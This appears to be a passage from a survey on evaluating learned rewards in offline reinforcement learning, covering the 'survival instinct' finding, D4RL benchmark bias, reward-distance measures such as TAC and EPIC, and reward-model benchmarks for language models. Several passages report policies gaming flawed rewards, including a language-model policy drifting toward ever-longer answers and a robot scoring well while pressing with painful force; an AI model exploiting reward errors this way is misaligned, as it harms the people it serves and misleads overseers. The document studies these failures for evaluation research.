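Copying explains why a trivial reward can match the recordings, but not why it sometimes beats them. To study this, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, including those for tuning. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. In the hopper-medium recordings, the robot stays up for 457 steps on average. An agent trained on these recordings with a zero reward stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000 steps, while one trained with the same algorithm and the true reward stayed up for 808.

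Their explanation starts from a small grid containing a key worth 1 and lava worth −1. A recording stops early if the agent touches lava and otherwise continues until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely, so the recordings cover what happens next however far ahead it plans. Pessimism makes the agent treat anything beyond the recordings as very bad.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agent plans 15 steps ahead, the time limit is 10 steps, and each step outside the data carries a penalty of 5. In one run the agent touches lava at step 4, in another it wanders until the time limit, and in a third it reaches the key.

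| Run | Steps outside the data | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava | 11 | −55 | −51 at most | −54 |
| Wanders | 5 | −25 | −15 at most | −25 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 0 | 0 | 0 at least | −1 |

Reaching the key scores highest in every column, even when the reward penalises touching it. If the penalty for a step outside the data were only 0.1, the three runs would score −0.1, −0.5 and −1 under the reversed reward, and the agent would choose the lava. Good behaviour here therefore requires both strong pessimism and recordings that stop when something goes wrong. In the researchers' own grid, all three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which reached the key, while copying the recordings failed.

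Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm given a wrong reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions,}$$

where $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under that reward. The policy is also nearly optimal for the true reward if these conditions hold:

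- The recordings cover everything the best policy does.
- The wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- The data has a positive bias: for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that nearly solves the problem above loses at most about $\varepsilon$ of the best true return.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough that its policy would remain a good choice even if unrecorded actions had large negative rewards.
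- The recordings cover the solution of the constrained problem, and a small chance of leaving the data can add only a little to the wrong reward's return.

The learned policy then loses at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. This guarantee depends mainly on the positive-bias condition, which assumes that the policies left to choose from are already good. Li and colleagues show that the condition holds for recordings of an optimal policy and for recordings in which longer runs come closer to the best possible behaviour, which they call length bias. They prove the pessimism condition for ATAC and PSPI, two of the algorithms in their experiments, but not for IQL or CQL, which papers on learned rewards use far more often.

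### Which recordings have this bias

In D4RL, the length bias depends on how runs end. A hopper or walker run stops when the robot falls, so long runs tend to be good ones. In hopper-medium, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, and walker2d-medium also has a strong length bias. The medium-replay datasets for these two robots have less length bias because they mix runs from many versions of a policy. Half-cheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't show which runs are better.

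The table gives normalized scores for ATAC, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the score with the true reward minus the higher of the scores with the two trivial rewards, zero and random.

| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | −5.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 22.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 | −7.5 |
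| Walker, medium | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 9.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 13.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 | 12.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 8.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 | 13.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 45.1 |

For the hopper and walker, the "true" column comes from runs without the steps in which the robot falls. Li and colleagues removed those steps from every wrong-reward run, because an algorithm would otherwise treat lying on the ground as a recorded state where the robot could safely remain. ATAC handles the removal well, but IQL doesn't. On walker medium-expert, IQL scored 111.0 with the true reward and all the steps. Without the falling steps, it scored 28.0 with the true reward and 106.2 with a zero reward. IQL's low zero-reward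 scores on hopper and walker medium-replay, around 16, don't show that it needs a good reward there, because it scored 6.1 and 0.7 with the true reward and the same steps missing.

The researchers also used the true score to tune one or two settings for each dataset and reward, which somewhat improves the results for the wrong rewards. The comparison is fair for papers that also tune their learned rewards by true score, because their results benefit in the same way.

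Li and colleagues propose a single number for the bias of a dataset:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\}}$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the estimate is 100/20, or 5. A worst return of 90 gives 10, and one that equals the best makes the estimate infinite.

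This number is less useful for choosing a benchmark for reward models. With 100 as the best score, half-cheetah medium gets 1.7 and hopper medium-replay gets 1.9, so they look equally demanding. But even the true reward reaches only 51 on the half-cheetah data, so a reward model can gain only 8 points there, compared with 22 on the hopper data. The gap between the scores for the true reward and the best trivial reward directly measures how much a reward model can gain.

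### What the published locomotion scores can show

The locomotion averages for Uni-RLHF's labels come from these same nine datasets. ATAC with a zero reward averages 70.0 across them, while Uni-RLHF's average for human labels with a step-wise reward model and IQL is 73.3. An average in the seventies is therefore weak evidence of a well-learned reward. Because the algorithms and tuning also differ, the 3.3-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the human labels.

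With ATAC, two datasets, half-cheetah medium-expert and hopper medium-replay, account for about 65% of the total difference in scores between training with the true reward and training with a zero reward. Hopper medium and hopper medium-expert contribute nothing to that difference, so they can be used to compare policy algorithms but hardly to compare reward models. More than half of DTR's lead over FTB came from hopper medium. ATAC scores 94.0 on that dataset with a zero reward, which is higher than DTR's score, so a better learned reward is not needed to explain DTR's lead there.

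DTR also builds on the Decision Transformer, and Li and colleagues found that rewards have little effect on that algorithm's performance. Its average score over the nine datasets is 70.9 with the true reward and 68.1 with every reward set to zero. DTR may be more sensitive to rewards because of its Q-function, and running it with a zero reward would show how sensitive it is.

With some algorithms, even the two informative datasets are not useful for judging a reward. On half-cheetah medium-expert, CQL scored 81.2 with a zero reward and 75.2 with the true one. On hopper medium-replay, AWR's score did not drop in Shin and colleagues' test. Weak dependence on the reward could also explain why Pang and colleagues' diffusion model did fairly well with only two comparisons per dataset.

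### How much of the gap a learned reward closes

Researchers could report how far a learned reward moves the score from the trivial result towards the true-reward result:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{trivial}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Suppose policies score 70 when trained on the trivial reward, 80 on the true reward and 76 on the learned reward. The learned reward closes 60% of the gap between the trivial and true rewards, although 76 out of 80 looks like 95% of the possible performance. The share of the gap closed is also sensitive to noise when the gap is narrow. An error of 3 points in the learned reward's score would change the share to 30% or 90%.

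Shin and colleagues' results are enough to calculate it. In the next table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. The learned rewards come from scripted comparisons chosen with the disagreement method.

| Dataset | Best trivial reward | Learned reward | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 12.8 | 93.5 | 93% |
| Medium maze | −11.5 | 86.4 | 88% |
| Merging traffic | −72.5 | 89.0 | 94% |
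| Half-cheetah, random | 80.0 | 113.7 | 169% |
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 93.6 | No gap |

The results on the mazes and the traffic task are good evidence that the learned rewards contain information about the task. On hopper-medium, the control, a constant reward, did better than the learned reward's 93.6, so that high score doesn't show that the learned reward is good. The 169% for half-cheetah is hard to interpret because AWR barely learned the task with the true reward, so any small improvement becomes a large percentage.

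The strongest result with human labels comes from a pilot study in the medium maze. Six people answered 100 comparisons each, and OPRL chose 15 of the 600 to train on. The resulting policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for the better trivial reward, so the learned reward closed 88% of the gap between those two. Training on 15 pairs drawn at random gave 122.5, so the study supports the quality of the learned reward but not OPRL's method of choosing comparisons.

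### Is robustness to bad rewards a fault?

A policy that tolerates errors in its reward is an advantage for someone who wants a working robot. Li and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as doubly robust, since it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data has a positive bias. They suggest using this deliberately by controlling which behaviour goes into a dataset. They tested this on 16 safety datasets by deleting every step that incurred a safety cost and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of specialised safe-learning methods, except on tasks that involve driving in circles, where safety costs stayed high.

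This robustness helps only when the recorded behaviour is biased towards what the user wants. Suppose a delivery robot's logs contain only fast runs because the company deleted the slow ones. A hospital that wants quiet, slow deliveries at night could collect perfect comparisons and still get a fast robot. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased in the wrong direction, and that relabelling it with a different reward may not easily correct its social biases. People most need reward learning when they want something different from the recorded behaviour, and a benchmark doesn't test that case if its recordings are already biased towards the desired behaviour.

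More varied recordings give the algorithm better behaviour to find, but they also let the policy act in more ways without leaving the data, so it relies more heavily on the reward. If the labels are poor, a narrow dataset may lead to a better policy. A benchmark for reward models should use varied data because the policy's score then depends more on the reward.

### What newer studies use

Choi and colleagues, who introduced LiRE, cite both findings as their reason for building new datasets from simulated robot-arm and body-control tasks. Most of their analysis uses medium-replay data. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for policies trained with IQL. Both learned rewards were trained on 500 scripted comparisons.

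| Task | True reward | Standard reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 88.3 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Press button behind wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Open drawer | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

The first three tasks clearly distinguish the reward models. In these tasks, a robot trained on a poorly learned reward fails most of the time, so the recordings and IQL alone don't guarantee success. The drawer-opening task doesn't distinguish these two models, so the newer datasets also need to be checked task by task. Training on the true reward doesn't always give the best score, since LiRE did better on the button behind the wall.

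Marking a robot-arm run as finished when the arm reaches its goal can bring the bias back. When Li and colleagues did this, training with wrong rewards often worked as well as copying the recordings, or better. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one, while copying succeeded 58% of the time. Without the marker, every run would last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues expect that the bias would generally disappear.

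Some later papers have used different datasets for this reason. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the LiRE datasets because policies trained with random or constant rewards do poorly on them. Yang and colleagues mostly avoided D4RL and also cite the survival-instinct paper.

Other papers still rely on D4RL. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, uses its medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion data along with robot-arm tasks. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* partly avoids the problem by comparing learned rewards directly with the true reward, in addition to reporting policy returns. It moves its robot-hand results to a supplement because the returns vary a lot between runs and are similar for all the reward models. This could be because the datasets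 can't distinguish between the reward models, or because the models are similar in quality.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) still describes D4RL as the most widely used benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, although nobody actively maintains its original code. The Minari library has partly replaced that code and hosts new versions of the datasets, but switching to it won't remove the bias if the new recordings also stop whenever the robot falls.

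A trivial-reward control needs no labels or reward model. Each of Li and colleagues' runs took about five and a half hours on one cloud machine, so three zero-reward runs on each of the nine locomotion datasets would take about 150 machine-hours.

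## Measuring a learned reward directly

A trivial-reward control still requires training a policy for every reward. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the reward model's outputs directly with the true reward or with human rankings. Yu and colleagues note that policy scores depend on the training algorithm and chance as well as the reward, so they recommend combining several kinds of evaluation. Direct comparison is difficult mainly because two rewards can differ at almost every step and still make the same behaviour optimal.

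### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. If the factor is 10, the returns of delivery routes A, B and C change from 3, 2 and 0 to 30, 20 and 0, and A is still the best route.

Adding a constant to every step's reward is also harmless if all runs have the same length. Adding 1 per step raises the returns of the three-step routes to 6, 5 and 3, which leaves their order unchanged. If runs can end early, a constant can change the task, as in the earlier example where −1 per step became +1 and the robot did best by never arriving.

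Potential shaping, as with the corridor bonus that the robot loses again on leaving, is harder to spot. It gives each state a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Suppose the inside of the lift has a potential of 2, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and $\gamma = 1$. Route B's rewards change from 1, 0, 1 to 1, 2, −1. Waiting for the lift now looks like the best step and leaving the lift looks like the worst, but the return is still 2.

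Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that for runs that never end, shaping lowers the expected return by the average potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore preserves the order of runs that start in the same state, but it can reorder clips from a stored dataset, which usually start and end in different places.

Reward learning can produce a shaped reward by accident. When people judge by regret but the researcher fits returns, the model learns the optimal advantage. This is the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential, at least when outcomes involve no chance. If a robot is five steps from the address and the true reward is −1 per step, a step towards the address gets a shaped reward of −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 and a step away gets −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. Walking towards the address is the best choice under both the true reward and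 the shaped one.

This equivalence applies to the best policy, which a real algorithm may not find. IQL, for instance, is sensitive to reward scale, and designers use shaping because it can speed up learning.

### Accuracy, correlation and rankings

The simplest measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs the reward model orders as the labels do. Another is the correlation between learned and true rewards over recorded steps. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues propose, compares the learned ranking of whole runs with a person's ranking:

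$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order under the learned reward and in the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means a reversed ranking.

For the three routes, with A above B above C as the human ranking, three learned rewards might give:

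| Learned reward | Route A | Route B | Route C | Correlation | Accuracy | TAC | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 100% | 1 | A |
| Swaps B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.33 | A |
| Swaps A and B | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 67% | 0.33 | B |

The reward with the highest correlation is the only one that sends the robot down the wrong route. Accuracy and TAC rate the shaped reward as correct, but they don't distinguish a harmless mistake in ranking two poor routes from a harmful mistake in ranking the best two.

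Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1. This doesn't hold with ties. If the learned reward gave A and B equal returns, $P$ would be 2 and $X$ would be 1, for a TAC of 0.82. People can also rank uncertain outcomes. Muslimani and colleagues imagine a car with a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would stay parked. That one reversal among six pairs lowers TAC to 0.67.

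In their small grid game, ranking 12 runs gave nearly the same result as ranking 1,200, but the choice of runs matters a good deal. The hopper-medium recordings have such a strong length bias that a constant reward of 1 would rank whole runs nearly perfectly. On such data, TAC needs its own trivial-reward control.

Whole-run rankings also don't measure how a return is divided among the steps. In the earlier stitching example, the learned reward gave every recorded route its correct return, so its TAC was 1, but it still led the robot through the lobby.

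### Distances between rewards

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions. For example, suppose a world has two places, a hall and a lift, with $\gamma = 1$ and staying put counted as a move. Moving from the hall to the lift earns 1, and every other move earns 0. The average reward is 0.5 for moves that start in the hall, 0 for moves that start in the lift, and 0.25 overall, so the standard form of entering the lift is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If the lift gets a potential of 2, entering it earns 3 and leaving it earns −2. The averages become 1.5, −1 and 0.25, and the standard form is still 3 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

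EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so if runs end early and the comparison leaves out what happens after the end, EPIC can treat two rewards as equivalent when they aren't.

The averages are a problem for stored data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between cells. A robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A reward network will output numbers for the impossible moves, but the data doesn't constrain those numbers. A log also contains true rewards only for steps that happened.

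Three later distances change the standard form:

- DARD takes account of how the environment responds to actions, so its averages use more realistic moves. It is still sensitive to moves missing from the sample.
- STARC is a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. They bound the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward both above and below, while EPIC bounds it only above. The versions that track this loss best need value functions, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating these can cost as much as training a policy.
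- SRRD, their own distance, adds further averages to cope with sparse and uneven samples. In their tests it found rewards from the same agent more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, than the older distances did. That is useful for telling agents apart, but it isn't a test of whether SRRD predicts policy quality.

| Measure | What it needs besides the learned reward | What it ignores | Usable on a fixed dataset? |
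|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Held-out comparisons | Scale, size of gaps | Yes |
| TAC | A ranking of runs | Scale, size of gaps, shaping if runs share a start | Yes |
| Correlation | True reward | Scale, shifts | Yes, if it records true rewards |
| EPIC | True reward | Scale, shifts, shaping | Only with broad coverage |
| DARD | True reward, environment's responses | Scale, shifts, shaping | Only with broad coverage |
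| STARC | True reward, often value functions | Scale, shifts, shaping | With difficulty |
| SRRD | True reward | Scale, shifts, shaping | Yes, by design |

Only accuracy and TAC can evaluate a learned reward using human judgments alone. The distances can also compare two learned rewards, which could show whether the same person's ratings and demonstrations agree.

### Do these measures predict the policy?

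In their simulated comparison of six feedback types, Metz and colleagues correlated each learned reward with the true reward on separate recordings. On the simulated bodies, the correlation was high for most types but lower for demonstrations and corrections, whose labels depend on the expert policies. Across environments, the correlation was only weakly related to the return of the trained policy. On Ant, for example, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the policies did poorly. On Humanoid, the policies came close to the experts even though the correlations were lower than on the other bodies, particularly for demonstrations.

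Shaping could explain the Humanoid result, because a reward for expert-like movement may resemble the optimal advantage. But it can't explain the Ant result, where the learned rewards were already close to the true one. The Ant policies may have exploited errors in the learned rewards in states unlike those in the recordings.

Baur and colleagues report EPIC distances on three grids for eleven combinations of feedback types, all trained with MAVRL. The rank correlations below come from their published averages and should be strongly negative if the distance is useful.

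| Grid | Range of distances | All four types: distance | All four types: score | Rank correlation of distance and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.481–0.651 | 0.481 | 100.0 | −0.42 |
| Sparse reward | 0.380–0.520 | 0.383 | 100.0 | −0.06 |
| Trap | 0.520–0.719 | 0.520 | 95.3 | −0.67 |

With eleven points, only the trap grid's correlation is larger than chance would usually produce. Distance and performance disagree on the cliff grid, although Baur and colleagues write that they disagree only on the sparse grid, where the reward with the lowest distance scored 82.3. On the cliff grid, demonstrations with stops have a worse distance than ratings alone (0.626 against 0.593) but a much higher score (99.2 against 41.1). The perfect score on that grid didn't require an accurate reward, since a distance of 0.481 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.54.

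The largest test comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), which studied rewards that language models write as code and revise after seeing the policies those rewards produce. It measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the environment's reward, for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated bodies. Distances on the arm tasks were 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within tasks, the pooled rank correlation between distance and policy score was −0.08 for the arm and +0.08 for the bodies, though correlations on single tasks reached 0.4 in either direction. The search improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the environment's. On the arm, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

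These correlations are weaker evidence against EPIC than they seem. Every reward tested had won its round and was already far closer to the reference than random rewards were, so EPIC had to rank good rewards, which is harder than separating good from bad. On the arm tasks, the policy score is the success rate, but the reference is a hand-made reward with extra terms for reaching and grasping, so a reward can differ from the reference and still encourage success. The policies also trained for only a million steps, so their scores may partly reflect how easy each reward is to learn from, which EPIC is designed not to measure.

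Muslimani and colleagues found some evidence that TAC helps people choose between rewards. They asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the grid game. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. However, the "expert" ranking behind TAC came from the game's own score, and the researchers chose pairs that differed in scale or range, which makes formulas hard to compare by eye.

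### Poor measures, or a poor test?

The correlations may be weak because the measures are poor. They average over many steps or pairs, while a policy's return depends mostly on how the reward scores the few best achievable behaviours. The Ant results support this explanation, as does the route table, where a harmless error and a harmful one get the same TAC.

The other reading is that policy scores are a poor test of the reward. A policy trained offline can do well with a reward of zero, as happened with the hopper, and a policy trained by interaction can also do well when the reward has large errors. On Baur and colleagues' trap grid, the reward learned from one demonstration was at a distance of 0.708 from the true reward, about the same as an unrelated reward, but the policy trained on it still scored 46.5.

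In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill argue for measuring alignment without training policies. In their tasks, which include pandemic rules and insulin dosing, training takes a lot of resources and nobody can compute the best policy. They also argue that TAC checks how a reward ranks all kinds of behaviour, while a policy score covers only the behaviour that training found. For each task, they computed TAC over 500 runs saved while policies trained on the true reward. Some rewards written by a language model had negative TAC values, as low as −0.37, meaning they ordered more pairs of runs wrongly than correctly.

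A negative TAC is good evidence that a reward is bad, but a high TAC is weaker evidence that it is good, because runs from policies that pursue the true reward are unlikely to include the tricks that a flawed reward would encourage. This is less of a problem in offline reinforcement learning, where pessimism keeps the policy near the recordings, though the policy can still stitch parts of them into runs that nobody ranked.

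The policy score is the better guide for someone who needs one working policy in one environment, but the learned reward's distance from the true reward matters more to someone who wants to reuse it elsewhere. On the cliff and trap grids, the reward learned from all four feedback types had the lowest distance, and it also held up better than single-type rewards when actions began to fail at random. These are only two grids, but the result is what one would expect if direct measures capture something that a single policy score misses.

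### The same problem in language models

Language-model developers mostly judge reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks of ranked answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, were associated with worse results after training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also compared reward models' scores on the test with their performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

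The results were different for PPO training. Among 17 reward models, those with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Policies also did worse when their training prompts differed from the reward model's. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself.

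Later studies mostly agree. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The policies trained on them both earned steadily rising rewards, but on outside tests one kept improving and the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a small reward model led its policy to write longer and longer answers, and that such weaknesses mattered more than benchmark scores.

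A benchmark closer to the reward model's intended use may better predict how well trained policies perform. For 17 reward models, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in trained policies' performance, while its own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark is more strongly linked to policy quality than other benchmarks are. Both results come from the benchmarks' developers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) addresses the problem in the route table by weighting each wrong ranking by how much it would harm training. This usually improves the prediction, though the link to policy performance can remain weak.

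Best-of-N sampling and offline reinforcement learning both choose among existing behaviour, so ranking accuracy may predict offline results better than it predicts PPO results. None of these studies tests this for robots.

### When people are the only judges

Without a true reward, researchers can measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons, or collect a human ranking of whole runs to compute TAC. Both show whether the reward model has captured people's judgments of recorded behaviour. Someone has to watch the new policy to find out whether it does what people want, as the five judges of human-like walking did for Uni-RLHF.

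*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how hard it can be to judge a trained policy's behavior. Two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Agreement between completion ratings and benchmark scores also varied by task: 0.78 for the robot arm, 0.57 for simple simulated bodies, 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids.

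Sometimes the problem was in the benchmark. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

In other cases the video made behavior hard to judge. One policy for scratching a patient's arm scored well on the reference reward while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. People can't see force on a screen, and they judged speed badly when the gait was poor. Some camera angles hid the outcome until the researchers noticed and rendered the clips again.

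People who label clips for a reward model and people who judge the final policy from similar videos miss the same faults. If they can't see that a robot presses too hard, the reward won't penalise it and the judges won't notice it. Judges therefore need measurements such as force and speed alongside the video. They should also see policies trained on a trivial reward, without being told which ones they are, because a policy trained on good recordings can look competent even with a trivial reward.
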